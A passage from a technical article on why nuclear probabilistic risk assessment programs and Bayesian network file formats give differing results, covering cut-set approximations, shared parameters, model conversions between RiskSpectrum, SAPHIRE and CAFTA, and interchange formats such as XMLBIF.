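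Vedros and colleagues work through an example with four systems, T1 to T4. Damage occurs if T1 fails, if T1 works but T2 and T3 both fail, or if T1 and T2 work but T4 fails. The systems depend on nine basic events, some of which they share, and each event has a probability of 0.3.

| Method | T1 fails | T2 and T3 fail | T4 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, ordinary cut sets | 0.5541 | 0.0270 | 0.3630 | 0.9441 |
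| BDD, ordinary cut sets | 0.5541 | 0.0270 | 0.3630 | 0.9441 |
| Upper bound, successes included | 0.5541 | 0.0093 | 0.1932 | 0.7566 |
| BDD, successes included (exact) | 0.5541 | 0.0093 | 0.1461 | 0.7095 |
| Proposed correction | 0.5541 | 0.0120 | 0.1602 | 0.7263 |

The standard technique gives 0.9441, a third more than the exact 0.7095. Switching to a BDD makes no difference if it works from the same cut sets, because they leave out the information about successes. With every basic event at 0.5, the standard technique would give a total of 1.56, which is impossible for a probability.

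To give the exact answer, each cut set also has to list the events that must not happen. According to Vedros and colleagues, this isn't feasible for a full plant model. They propose separately calculating the probability that the successful systems work, then multiplying the ordinary cut sets by it. The result is still 2% too high, partly because T2 and T4 share a basic event, so T4 is less likely to fail when T2 works.

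The size of the error also depends on how the analyst arranges the model. The Idaho team's generic plant model in SAPHIRE computes each path separately and adds up the results, while most commercial plants' models combine all the paths under a single OR gate. Pooling the example's ordinary cut sets under one gate and applying the upper bound gives about 0.72 instead of 0.94. Two analysts could therefore agree on every system and input, use the same approximation, and still get very different results.

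Including successes can introduce an error in the other direction. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer tested a fault tree in which A matters if X occurs, B matters if it does not, and a third failure is sufficient alone. Every probability was 0.2, and the exact answer was 0.36. RiskSpectrum's default treatment of successes gave 0.3856. The more detailed treatment, combined with the min-cut upper bound, gave 0.3549, which is below the exact answer and therefore not an upper bound. The formula assumes that cut sets are independent or tend to occur together, but here one cut set requires X and another requires its absence. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer expected the next release of the engine to change this, in which case the same file with the same settings would give a different answer.

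### Shared uncertain parameters

Programs that use Monte Carlo sampling for uncertain inputs can also differ in which basic events get the same random draw in each round, even when they use identical distributions.

Suppose a plant has two identical pumps, and nobody is sure of their failure probability p. For any given p, the pumps fail independently, so the chance of losing both is p². If the engine draws one value of p per round and uses it for both pumps, the result is the average of p². If it draws a separate value for each pump, the result is the square of the average p. The first figure is higher because an unusually high shared value raises the failure probability of both pumps at once.

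The gap between separate and shared draws can be large when the distribution of p is wide. PRA analysts often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, and describe its width by an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. An error factor of 10 means that the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln(10)/1.645 ≈ 1.40. For a lognormal distribution, the average of p² divided by the square of the average p is exp(σ²), or about 7.1 here. If the average p is 0.001, separate draws give a probability of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ for losing both pumps, and shared draws give 7.1 × 10⁻⁶. The difference is small for narrow distributions. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.001 and 0.002, the ratio is only 1.04.

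In an Open-PSA file, the analyst can make basic events share an uncertain value by naming the parameter. In each round, XFTA uses one value for two basic events that refer to the same named parameter, but draws a separate value for each if they have their own copies of the distribution. Rauzy warns that these two models "are NOT the same". *Dynamic and Classic PSA Plant Model Comparison* (Berchtold and Eraerds, 2023) reports that several basic events can also share a parameter in RiskSpectrum, and that SAPHIRE has "template events" for the same purpose.

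An auditor could easily miss this error. Most programs also report a point estimate, which they calculate from the average inputs without random draws. For the two pumps, the point estimate is 10⁻⁶ with or without the link. A copy of the model that kept every number but lost the link would match the original's point estimate, but its mean would be too low by a factor of seven.

### Comparisons between named programs

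Berchtold and Eraerds work at GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, and compared RiskSpectrum with SAPHIRE. In their scenario, a leaking pipe floods part of a reactor building unless the staff notice the leak, diagnose it correctly and close a valve. They moved an existing RiskSpectrum model to SAPHIRE, partly by hand, and computed the probability of flooding after a leak in both programs:

| | RiskSpectrum | SAPHIRE |
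|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 1.71 × 10⁻³ | 1.71 × 10⁻³ |
| Mean | 1.72 × 10⁻³ | 2.15 × 10⁻³ |
| Median | 2.12 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.98 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5th percentile | 1.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.21 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 95th percentile | 5.90 × 10⁻³ | 6.66 × 10⁻³ |

Matching point estimates is an easy test here, because failed diagnosis accounts for about 99.6% of the result. Its probability, 1.7 × 10⁻³, is an input, so both programs returned roughly the number the analysts entered. With one event so dominant, the programs have almost no double counting or truncation to handle differently.

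The means differ by 25%, which Berchtold and Eraerds don't explain. Shared parameters are an unlikely cause when a single event dominates. Random sampling alone could explain the difference. If the result is roughly lognormal with this spread, the mean of 1,000 samples has a standard error of about 25%. But the paper doesn't give the number of samples, so a real difference between the programs is also possible. For example, they define triangular and histogram distributions differently.

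Berchtold and Eraerds say that few comparisons of such programs exist. They cite one, a 2021 conference paper by Prassad and colleagues, whose title refers to dynamic studies of an advanced reactor using a program called RAVEN.

They also modelled the flood in MCDET, GRS's own program for simulating how events unfold over time. Its preliminary answer was about 5 × 10⁻⁶, some 340 times lower than the other two. A reader who saw only the three results might blame the software, but the gap comes mainly from different assumptions about what the staff would do. In the MCDET model, if the control room misdiagnoses the leak, two operators go to look and are certain to find it, a step that the fault tree model doesn't include.

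Bouissou and colleagues found a large gap with a different cause. Their benchmark was the emergency power model mentioned above, which has 81 basic events. In this system, a backup starts only after the equipment before it has failed. FIGSEQ calculates the probabilities of individual failure sequences, YAMS uses Monte Carlo sampling, and STORM solves equations for all the states the system can be in. All three take the order of failures into account. RiskSpectrum received a translation into an ordinary fault tree, which doesn't. Without repairs, the programs gave these probabilities of losing power:

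| Program | Within 100 hours | Within 1,000 hours | Within 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIGSEQ | 3.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.99 × 10⁻³ | 0.359 |
| YAMS | 3.23 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.05 × 10⁻³ | 0.359 |
| STORM | 3.50 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.93 × 10⁻³ | 0.360 |
| RiskSpectrum | 2.81 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.74 × 10⁻² | 0.407 |

At 100 hours, RiskSpectrum's figure is eight times higher than FIGSEQ's. The most important cut sets have five events: the plant loses its grid connection, fails to power itself, loses two diesel generators and then loses a last backup generator. Five events can be arranged in 120 orders, but only two are possible here, because only the two diesel generators can fail in either order. The fault tree allows all 120. RiskSpectrum used a binary decision diagram for this calculation, but that couldn't correct the problem because the fault tree contains no information about the order of events.

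The other three programs agree much better, though not quite as well as the paper claims. Bouissou and colleagues write that STORM's results always lie within FIGSEQ's bounds, but in their own table the results at 100 and 1,000 hours lie about 1% outside. This gap doesn't matter for most decisions, but it's a sign that the two programs may not have been solving exactly the same model.

Ignoring the order doesn't always change the result this much. When the team allowed repairs, the prototype method in RiskSpectrum gave a result 3.5 times higher than FIGSEQ's. On a similar model of a data centre's power supply, in which the diesel generators all start at once, the ratio was only 1.03. RiskSpectrum was also much faster, which is why people accept the approximation for models of entire plants.

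### "Can we trust PRA?"

Epstein and Rauzy's *Can we trust PRA?* (journal version dated June 2005 in Open-PSA's *Bibliography*) is the best-known attack on these approximations. They argued that comparing programs could never have shown how accurate the approximations were, because all the available programs used the same basic approach.

Epstein and Rauzy used BDDs to check the classical approach on a large event tree model from the nuclear industry, computing all 181 of its sequences exactly. They report that the classical approach gave wrong frequencies in a significant proportion of cases and, to a lesser extent, misjudged how much individual components matter. They admitted that one model can't support definitive conclusions, but thought it was enough to "ring the alarm bell". The NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* from October 2007 records Epstein and Ken Canavan of EPRI, the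 research institute behind CAFTA, presenting on next-generation PRA software to the regulator's advisers, with Rauzy also present.

Later tests support a narrower version of the criticism. Nusbaumer compared the classical approach with exact results for Leibstadt and found it accurate for accidents that begin with a fault inside the plant, such as an equipment failure. The approach failed for external events such as earthquakes, and for the analysis of what happens after core damage, where probabilities are typically much higher. This fits the arithmetic above, and it means the answer to Epstein and Rauzy's question depends on which part of the model is being calculated.

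In 2018, Zvoncek and Nusbaumer measured how the calculation method affects the result by running the full Leibstadt model twice in RiskSpectrum with the same truncation limit. The first run used the min-cut upper bound and treated successes as certain. The second used RiskSpectrum's BDD method and estimated the probability of success.

| Core damage per year | Upper bound | BDD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
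| All causes | 1.55 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ | −33.5% |
| Earthquakes | 9.75 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.54 × 10⁻⁷ | −43.2% |
| Transients (disturbances in normal operation) | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.13 × 10⁻⁷ | −5.5% |

The plant's calculated risk fell by a third between the two runs, although the plant, the model and the program stayed the same. The approximation exaggerates some risks much more than others, so it also affects the ranking of priorities. Earthquakes made up 63% of the total in the first run and 52% in the second. The estimate of fuel damage from fires while the plant is shut down fell by 66%. The two runs differ in both the formula and the treatment of success, so the totals can't be used to work out how much each contributed to the change.

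The BDD figure is not exact either. RiskSpectrum builds its diagram from the list of cut sets instead of the original tree, includes only the most important cut sets, and uses the min-cut upper bound for the rest. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer found that the result kept falling as they moved more cut sets into the diagram, until the program reached a memory limit. For earthquakes, they had to include a smaller share of the cut sets. The separate BDD results for all the causes add up to 1.07 × 10⁻⁶, about 4% more than the overall BDD result, and the smaller share used for earthquakes may be part of the reason.

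RiskSpectrum's developers describe the problem in more detail in *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2026). If the diagram grows beyond a set number of nodes, or the computer runs out of memory, the engine automatically moves more cut sets to the upper bound. The engine may therefore not use the requested setting.

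The result also depends on how the engine combines the two parts. Suppose that, once an earthquake has happened, the diagram gives a 0.7 probability of core damage and the upper bound gives 0.2 for the remaining cut sets. The engine normally treats the parts as independent and gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. If both parts contain events that can't happen together, such as maintenance on two systems that are never out of service at the same time, the older algorithm adds the probabilities and gets 0.90. Bäckström and colleagues concede that this can be less accurate than using the upper bound for everything. Their new algorithm puts most of the leftover cut sets back into the diagram in groups, which should give lower and more accurate figures for severe earthquakes. An auditor using the new version could therefore fail to match an old report because the software has improved.

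## How well have transfers between nuclear risk programs worked?

Vedros and colleagues note that the NRC uses SAPHIRE and most US plant operators use CAFTA. RiskSpectrum is more common in many other countries. Checking a plant's risk figure in a second program therefore usually requires converting the model first. Engineers have done this several times, and the totals they report generally agree well. But the conversions needed a lot of manual work, and the published checks could have missed some kinds of error.

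In Japan, where RiskSpectrum and CAFTA are the two major programs, the regulator requires operators to show that their results are adequate by comparing them with results from other programs, according to *Automated PSA Platform Conversion* (Trull, Tanaka and Komori, 2024). The NRC reused an operator's data in a study that followed one plant's risks from equipment failures through to the consequences of a radioactive release. NRC staff took some failure probabilities from the plant's CAFTA model and tried to duplicate CAFTA's calculations. However, they also changed some of the plant's information to fit the NRC's own assumptions and methods, so a difference between the NRC's results and the operator's wouldn't necessarily point to a copying error.

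### The Brunsbüttel round trip

For the Open-PSA project's test, Relcon Scandpower, the maker of RiskSpectrum, wrote a program that exported the Brunsbüttel plant model to the exchange format and imported it back. Epstein and colleagues also mention smaller efforts with CAFTA, RISKMAN and ASTRA. ASTRA comes from outside the nuclear industry, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre used it for an independent validation.

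Epstein and colleagues call the results "completely successful" in the sense that the project had completed its list of tasks, which included test models, translators, the Brunsbüttel exercise and the Joint Research Centre's check. They also write that the project had achieved about 85% of its fundamental goal, which was for different programs to interpret an exported model in the same way. They don't explain how they arrived at 85%, but they warn that the remaining 15% may be harder, and they describe the process as validated at the "proof of concept" stage.

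Epstein and colleagues give no core damage frequency or number of cut sets from before or after the transfer, so readers can't tell how closely the two versions matched. A round trip is also a weak test of whether two programs agree. Suppose the exporter mistakenly swaps AND and OR gates, and the importer swaps them back. The attack model from the earlier sections would return to RiskSpectrum intact and still give 0.29, but any other program that read the file would get 0.56. A round trip can show whether the format can represent everything in the model, which was uncertain at the time, and the exercise led the project to propose additions to the format's grammar. The Joint Research Centre's check is potentially better evidence because it involved a different program, but Epstein and colleagues report only that it took place.

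### Two conversions to CAFTA

Trull and colleagues, from the US company EPM and Toshiba in Japan, converted an operator's model from an unnamed program to CAFTA. The old program stored each fault tree as a block of text, in which the position of a number or letter determined its meaning. The team wrote macros, small programs that run inside Excel, to turn these blocks into tables that CAFTA could import. The macros also linked fault trees that referred to each other and recorded any that were missing. To check the macros, the team converted several trees by hand and compared the results.

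The team converted the event trees manually because they were few and simple. The top logic, which connects the accident sequences to the fault trees of individual systems, was harder to produce. The old program was suited to large event trees with small fault trees, and CAFTA is suited to small event trees with large fault trees. In the attack example, a large event tree has separate steps for access, route B and route C. A CAFTA-style model could have two steps, "access gained?" and "any route works?", with a fault tree behind the second. Both versions give a 0.29 probability of success, but the first has two successful endings, with probabilities 0.20 and 0.09, and the second has only one. An analyst therefore can't compare the two models ending by ending. Trull and colleagues also simplified the top logic significantly, so this part of the work was closer to a rebuild than a transfer.

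Trull and colleagues report that the finished model matched the available results perfectly. But the original model was simple by US and emerging Japanese standards, and they admit that its results were "somewhat sparse". An exact match is good evidence against careless copying, because accidental errors rarely cancel to the last printed digit. But it provides no evidence about parts of the model that don't affect the few available results.

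According to Trull and colleagues, converting most of a model's files usually takes about a month, and reorganising the logic and fixing problems often takes another one to three months. In this project, the macros took two to three weeks and the top logic took about a week. The team can now repeat the whole conversion within days, which would help an auditor who receives a new version of the model every year. But the macros were designed for one model's structure, so a different model would probably need new ones.

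The other conversion involved a much more detailed comparison of results. In *The CAFTA Conversion Methodology from SAREX PSA Model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) converted a model of the APR1400, a South Korean reactor design, from SAREX to CAFTA. The engineering company KEPCO E&C developed SAREX, which is used in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The company was preparing for foreign projects, such as a planned reactor at Dukovany in the Czech Republic, where the owner or regulator might require a CAFTA model.

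The fault trees were relatively easy to move, because SAREX and CAFTA both favour small event trees with large fault trees, and SAREX can export fault trees in a format similar to one that CAFTA imports. The team turned the event trees into one big fault tree, in which each accident sequence is a combination of failures and successes, and included only the sequences that lead to core damage. The input data needed more care, because the programs use different names for the same things. SAREX's "Mean" field becomes "Factor" in CAFTA's table of basic events, but "Rate" in its table of shared failure data.

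Kim and colleagues compared results from SAREX and CAFTA, using a truncation limit of 10⁻¹³ in both programs. The core damage frequency was about 0.5% higher in CAFTA. When they compared the results for each initiating event, the largest difference was for loss of offsite power, and it was no more than 0.5%. They also reviewed more than 17,000 cut sets and found no SAREX cut set missing from the CAFTA results.

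The sample equaled about 3% of CAFTA's cut sets, so CAFTA had more than half a million. If the team chose the 17,000 at random, finding none missing would give 95% confidence that CAFTA had lost fewer than about 0.02% of SAREX's cut sets. But Kim and colleagues don't say how they chose the sample. They also don't report searching for cut sets that CAFTA had and SAREX didn't. Extra cut sets were the more likely problem, since CAFTA's total was slightly higher.

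### Moving models into and out of SAPHIRE

GRS, the German safety organisation, transferred its flooding model from RiskSpectrum to SAPHIRE with pyRiskRobot, an in-house tool it had built to automate repetitive changes to RiskSpectrum models. The tool reads RiskSpectrum's database and now also writes MAR-D, SAPHIRE's text format. Berchtold and Eraerds report that it transferred all the fault trees and the necessary basic events, parameters and house events. The team had to move the event trees and exchange events by hand.

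Berchtold and Eraerds conclude that analysts can choose freely between the two programs, with only qualitative differences such as usability and flexibility to consider. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one scenario dominated by a single event. They write that the tool can also move models from SAPHIRE to RiskSpectrum, but more could be lost in that direction, because their table has six probability distributions that only SAPHIRE offers and one that only RiskSpectrum offers. One of the six is the gamma distribution, which the paper's text includes among those that both programs define identically, so anyone who relies on the paper should check that case.

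South Africa's National Nuclear Regulator is working on the same transfer. In *A Study on Model Exchange Between RiskSpectrum and SAPHIRE PSA codes*, an abstract for the 2026 conference PSAM 18, Thabethe and Nevhorwa write that few solutions exist for it and that they aim to convert complete models. This is ambitious, because complete models include the event trees and exchange events that GRS had to move by hand. The abstract reports no results.

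SAPHIRE can export models in MAR-D, which the NRC's *SAPHIRE Vol. 7 Data Loading Manual* (2008) describes as a nonproprietary format for using, changing or storing a model outside the program. The manual suggests that an independent party could review the exported files. These can include fault trees, event tree rules, recovery rules and lists of cut sets, so a recipient can check a converted model against the original's cut sets as well as its total.

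A group at NC State University has tried to build on this. Hamza, Tezbasaran and Diaconeasa (2022), in *Methodology and Demonstration of Git-Based Configuration Control in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, suggested that MAR-D could lead to compatibility with CAFTA and RISKMAN, but left this for further investigation. Hamza and colleagues then presented a method for exchanging models between SAPHIRE and CAFTA, with a case study, at the American Nuclear Society's *18th International Probabilistic Safety Assessment and Analysis (PSA 2023)*. In June 2025, Aras, Earthperson and colleagues presented a tool for converting SAPHIRE models to the Open-PSA format, according to the American Nuclear Society. Such a tool would let an auditor run an NRC model in the open-source engine SCRAM without rebuilding it.

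Poor documentation has held back transfers between programs. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which develops SAPHIRE for the NRC, now has a separate version of the program's solver. Its input and output formats were complicated and undocumented, so the project had to describe them before other people could create or convert models for the solver. In *Advancing SAPHIRE*, Wood, Boyce and colleagues (2024) name model exchange as one of the challenges behind their research plan for SAPHIRE.

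### Which parts cause the most trouble

Three of the conversions are described in enough detail to compare how the teams handled each part of a model:

| Part of the model | Trull and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Berchtold and Eraerds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and basic events | macros | export and import | automatic |
| Event trees | by hand, with simplified top logic | turned into one fault tree, core damage only | by hand |
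| House events | – | model changed to reproduce their effects | automatic |
| Recovery rules or exchange events | – | recovery files rewritten | exchange events by hand |
| Shared failure data | macros and some manual work | fields matched between programs | automatic, then activated by hand |
| Names | changed, and shortened where necessary | field carried over | forbidden characters replaced |

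Three projects are too few to calculate failure rates, but the pattern is fairly clear. In all three, ordinary gates and basic events transferred without much trouble, but event trees needed manual work or restructuring. This is unsurprising because event trees behave like small programs, and each engine executes them differently.

Rules and switches are the next most common problem. Kim and colleagues describe SAREX's house event files as the most significant reason for changing the model. According to Vedros and colleagues, SAPHIRE's house events can be set to "true", "false" or "ignore", while those in the Open-PSA format can only be true or false. A converter must therefore express "ignore" through other parts of the model. RiskSpectrum can use a house event to replace one basic event with another. SAPHIRE has no similar feature, so the GRS team had to build the replacement into the fault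 trees.

These rules are also easy to omit from a transfer because they are often in separate files. The Korean team's CAFTA model had five input files: the fault tree, the failure data, the run settings, the flags that switch parts of the model on or off, and the recovery rules. An outsider who received only the fault tree and the failure data could run a calculation and get a plausible but wrong answer.

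Names determine which events a program treats as the same. CAFTA allows names of up to 31 characters, so Trull and colleagues shortened longer ones. If "B" and "C" in the attack example had long names that became identical when shortened, the program could merge them into one event. With a probability of 0.4 for that event, the answer would fall from 0.29 to 0.20. SAPHIRE doesn't allow the "@" sign, which is common in RiskSpectrum models, and replacing it carelessly could cause the same problem.

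### Why a matching total can be misleading

According to Trull and colleagues, analysts usually accept a conversion if the new results match the original to better than 90–95% and they can justify the known differences. The percentage is a poor test by itself. If somebody copies the attack model perfectly into an engine that adds up the cut sets, the result is 0.35, which is 21% too high, so the perfect copy fails. If the engine is exact but somebody has entered route C's probability as 0.25 instead of 0.3, the result is 0.275, about 95% of the original, so the faulty copy will probably pass. Justifying the differences is therefore the more valuable half of the convention, because the analyst has to find out what caused them.

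Even a much better match can hide errors that offset each other. If a conversion loses the earlier recovery rule, under which defenders stop half the attacks through route C, the answer rises from 0.245 to 0.29. If the copy also has 0.42 instead of 0.5 for the chance of access, the answer falls to 0.244, within 1% of the original. But a company that used the copy to decide whether to close route B would overestimate the remaining risk, at 0.126 instead of the original model's 0.075.

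Errors can also cancel exactly. If the conversion swaps the probabilities of routes B and C, the total is still 0.29. In the original, closing route B is better than closing route C because it leaves a risk of 0.15 instead of 0.20, but these two results are reversed in the copy.

A total can also match because most of the model hardly affects it. In the GRS flooding scenario, a copy that contained only the failed diagnosis would easily meet the usual standard.

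Comparing smaller parts of the result makes these errors harder to miss. Kim and colleagues found no difference above 0.5% for any initiating event, so large errors would have to cancel within a single initiating event, which is less likely than cancelling somewhere in the whole model. The percentage difference in the total is a weighted average of the differences for the individual initiating events. It can be close to the largest of them, the one for loss of offsite power, only if that event dominates the total or if most of the other results rose by a similar amount. A small, widespread increase would suggest a difference in how the programs calculate rather than a few copying mistakes.

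Cut set lists are an even finer check, as long as the analyst looks for both missing and extra entries. The analyst can also change the same input in both models and see whether the results move together, as in the example of closing route B. Text files can help locate the cause of a mismatch. Hamza and colleagues exported a small SAPHIRE model to MAR-D and tracked it with Git, which programmers use to record changes to their code. SAPHIRE can also compare two models itself, but Hamza and colleagues point out that it doesn't show which events have disappeared or exactly what has changed in the others. Missing events are among the first things to look for after a conversion.

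### Is model exchange "currently not feasible"?

Aras and Diaconeasa are much more pessimistic than the people who carried out the conversions. In their *Enhancement Assessment Framework for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools*, they grade software from 1 to 4, where 4 indicates the greatest need for improvement. They gave both SCRAM and SAPHIRE's separate solver a 4 for model exchange. They consider a framework for exchanging models between various programs "currently not feasible" and describe work in this area, including between SAPHIRE and CAFTA, as still at an early stage.

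The grade understates what skilled engineers can do. Under Aras and Diaconeasa's criteria, a 4 means exchange between programs isn't possible. A 3 requires only a well-documented exchange of fault trees with AND and OR gates, thoroughly tested with at least one engine. The Korean team moved a full reactor model, including its event trees, and compared the results from two programs in detail.

The poor grade is fairer as a judgment of whether an outsider can use an existing tool to convert any model. Trull and colleagues' macros suit one model, GRS's tool doesn't handle event trees, and the Korean team had to rewrite some of its files. Aras had helped to present the SAPHIRE converter only two months before posting the preprint, so the grade may also reflect how little such tools had been tested.

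Without a reliable converter, developers have to test their engines mostly on artificial models. *A Systematic Diagnostics and Enhancement Framework for Advancing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools* (Aras, Earthperson and Diaconeasa, 2026) includes generating models among its diagnostic steps, but not exchanging them. At the 2023 conference, Farag and colleagues compared SAPHIRE's solver with XFTA and SCRAM on artificial fault trees that included common cause failures. A generator can write the same tree in each engine's format, so no conversion is needed. But the generator that Aras and Diaconeasa describe produces only fault trees, so engines could give the same results on all of its models and still give different results for a real plant's event trees.

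## Can a Bayesian network be moved from one program to another intact?

Bayesian networks are simpler to transfer than event trees. If every variable has a finite list of states, the graph and the conditional probability tables define the model completely, so copying both correctly preserves everything that affects the result. But many risk models also have continuous variables, such as the cost of an attack, and formulas that connect them. The simple formats that most open-source tools share cannot represent either.

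### The search for a common format

Researchers and software companies tried to agree on a common format in the 1990s. The first proposal, the Bayesian Network Interchange Format (BNIF), grew out of informal exchanges and a meeting at the 1996 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), according to Microsoft Research's *XML Belief Network File Format*. D'Ambrosio's *Bayes Net Interchange Format Working Group* lists 19 people, including academics from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and other universities, and employees of companies whose programs would have to read the format, such as Microsoft, Hugin and Norsys (which makes Netica).

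Fabio Cozman of Carnegie Mellon simplified the proposed format so that programmers could easily write software to read it. *The Interchange Format for Bayesian Networks* describes Cozman's version, now usually called BIF. It covers only variables with a finite list of states, and Cozman left continuous variables as an open question. Microsoft had its own format, called DSC.

Participants in a panel discussion at the 1998 conference favoured moving to XML, and several agreed to publish drafts. Cozman, Marek Druzdzel and Daniel García wrote XMLBIF. The machine learning program Weka can read the format, and its *BIFReader* dates version 0.3 to 1998. Microsoft wrote XBN. In April 1999, The Cover Pages' *XML Belief Network File Format* (1999) reported that XBN was replacing DSC.

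By then the group had lowered its ambitions. Participants would compare proposals, and Microsoft Research wrote that the XML effort was "not directed towards producing an interchange format". Microsoft hoped that a few well-documented formats, plus converters, would provide much of the benefit of a standard. The developers of BNJ, a set of Bayesian network tools written in Java, took the same approach and had a converter for seven formats by spring 2000.

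XMLBIF spread slowly. Murphy (2001), in *File formats for OpenBayes*, counted three programs that used it: Cozman's JavaBayes, GeNIe and Netica. Murphy thought it clearly needed extending to continuous variables and to models that change over time. Arias, Díez and Palacios (2012), in *ProbModelXML. A format for encoding probabilistic graphical models*, complained that almost every format was still designed for a single program, and that Microsoft had removed DSC's web pages. They proposed ProbModelXML, a much broader format.

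The main obstacle was probably that the programs differed in what a network could contain. Discrete tables were the only feature they all supported. A company whose program also offered formulas or decisions needed its own format to save them, so supporting a shared format was extra work that mostly made it easier for customers to switch to another program.

### What each format can hold

Besides tables, a network may contain canonical gates, which are short rules that each replace a large table. The best known is the noisy-OR gate, in which each cause, if present, independently produces the effect with its own probability. Suppose an attacker who has access succeeds with probability 0.9 through route B if it is open, and 0.8 through route C if it is open. If both are open, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. A noisy-OR gate with ten causes needs ten numbers, or eleven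 if the effect can also happen without any of them, while the equivalent table has 1,024 rows.

Some networks, called influence diagrams, also include decisions and utilities, which measure how good or bad an outcome is. Evidence means the observed values an analyst has entered, such as "route B is closed".

All the formats below can store discrete tables. pyAgrum and pgmpy are open-source Python libraries, and bnlearn is a package for R.

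| Format | Continuous variables | Formulas | Noisy-OR and similar gates | Decisions and utilities | Evidence | Documentation | Readers include |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIF | no | no | informal note only | no | no | comments, properties | pyAgrum, pgmpy, bnlearn |
| XMLBIF | no | no | no | in pyAgrum's version | no | properties | pyAgrum, pgmpy, Weka |
| Hugin NET | yes | yes | as formulas | yes | separate file | yes | Hugin, GeNIe, pyAgrum, pgmpy, bnlearn |
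| Netica DNE | yes | yes | as formulas | yes | separate file | yes | Netica |
| GeNIe XDSL | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | GeNIe; in part, pyAgrum and pgmpy |
| UAI | no | no | no | no | separate file | no | toulbar2, pyAgrum, pgmpy |
| PMML 4.4 | four distributions | yes | no | no | no | yes | none of the three libraries |
| ProbModelXML | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | OpenMarkov; pgmpy in 2015 |

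A program that reads a format may not support every feature marked "yes" in the table. GeNIe's XDSL can store canonical gates and continuous variables, but aGrUM, the C++ library behind pyAgrum, loads only nodes with an ordinary probability table, according to its source code in *XDSLBNReader_tpl.h*. In the attack example, "success" follows with certainty from A, B and C, so an analyst using GeNIe might well make it a deterministic node, which GeNIe stores under a different tag. pyAgrum could then load A, B and C but leave out "success", and it might not give an error because no other variable depends on "success".

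AgenaRisk, a commercial program known for handling continuous variables and formulas, saves models in its own file format, which none of the three libraries reads. Unless somebody exports or rebuilds the model, an auditor who receives such a file will probably have to use software from AgenaRisk's maker and so can't check the results with an unrelated engine.

UAI files, at the other extreme, identify variables only by number, starting from 0, as toulbar2's *UAI and LG formats (.uai, .LG)* explains. The attack model's four variables would arrive as 0 to 3, and the recipient would need a separate key to tell which one was the attacker's access. Numbers are enough for comparing algorithms, as in the UAI conference competitions the format is named after, but an auditor needs the variable names.

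PMML is a general format for statistical and machine learning models, and DMG's *PMML 4.4* specifies how it represents Bayesian networks. A continuous variable can have a triangular, normal, lognormal or uniform distribution, with parameters given by formulas. In DMG's example, one variable's mean is 0.1x² + 0.6x + 1, where x is the value of its parent. A file can also include a suggested method of calculation and test cases with expected results, which would be useful to an auditor. DMG's example contains a mistake, though. One table has a column for values below 9 and another for values below 11, with different probabilities, so both apply to a value of 8. The second range should presumably start at 9.

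ProbModelXML is the most comprehensive of the open formats. It can store the designer's choice of algorithm, and it has a general-purpose tag for details that only one program uses. Arias and colleagues give the example of Elvira, an older program whose variables have both a name and a title. A converter can store the title in this tag and restore it when the network is moved back to Elvira. However, pgmpy is the only one of the three libraries known to have read ProbModelXML.

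### The attack example in XMLBIF

This is the attack model from the earlier sections:

```xml
<?xml version="1.0"?>
<BIF VERSION="0.3">
  <NETWORK>
    <NAME>attack</NAME>
    <VARIABLE TYPE="nature">
      <NAME>A</NAME>
      <OUTCOME>yes</OUTCOME> <OUTCOME>no</OUTCOME>
      <PROPERTY>label = Attacker gains access</PROPERTY>
    </VARIABLE>
    <VARIABLE TYPE="nature">
      <NAME>B</NAME>
      <OUTCOME>yes</OUTCOME> <OUTCOME>no</OUTCOME>
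    </VARIABLE>
    <VARIABLE TYPE="nature">
      <NAME>C</NAME>
      <OUTCOME>yes</OUTCOME> <OUTCOME>no</OUTCOME>
    </VARIABLE>
    <VARIABLE TYPE="nature">
      <NAME>success</NAME>
      <OUTCOME>yes</OUTCOME> <OUTCOME>no</OUTCOME>
    </VARIABLE>
    <DEFINITION> <FOR>A</FOR> <TABLE>0.5 0.5</TABLE> </DEFINITION>
    <DEFINITION> <FOR>B</FOR> <TABLE>0.4 0.6</TABLE> </DEFINITION>
    <DEFINITION> <FOR>C</FOR> <TABLE>0.3 0.7</TABLE> </DEFINITION>
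    <DEFINITION>
      <FOR>success</FOR>
      <GIVEN>A</GIVEN> <GIVEN>B</GIVEN> <GIVEN>C</GIVEN>
      <TABLE>1 0  1 0  1 0  0 1  0 1  0 1  0 1  0 1</TABLE>
    </DEFINITION>
  </NETWORK>
</BIF>
```

Each `VARIABLE` block names a variable and lists its states, and "nature" marks an ordinary uncertain variable. Each `DEFINITION` block gives a variable's parents and its table. Each pair in the last table gives the probabilities of success and failure for one combination of A, B and C. The combinations are in the order yes-yes-yes, yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes and yes-no-no, followed by the four in which the attacker has no access.

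The Open-PSA version of this model contains an AND gate and an OR gate, whereas here a reader has to work out the logic from 16 numbers. That is manageable with three parents, but an OR gate with 20 inputs would need a table of more than two million numbers.

### When a formula becomes a table

Now suppose that route C depends on an unpatched flaw, and the chance that C works rises by 0.03 for each day the defenders take to fix the flaw. The delay T is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 days. The model now has one continuous variable, T, and one formula, 0.03 × T. The average delay is 10 days, so C still works with probability 0.3 and the attack still succeeds with probability 0.29.

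To save this network as XMLBIF, a program has to do the following:

1. It divides T into intervals, for example five intervals of four days each.
2. It calculates the probability of each interval, which is 0.2.
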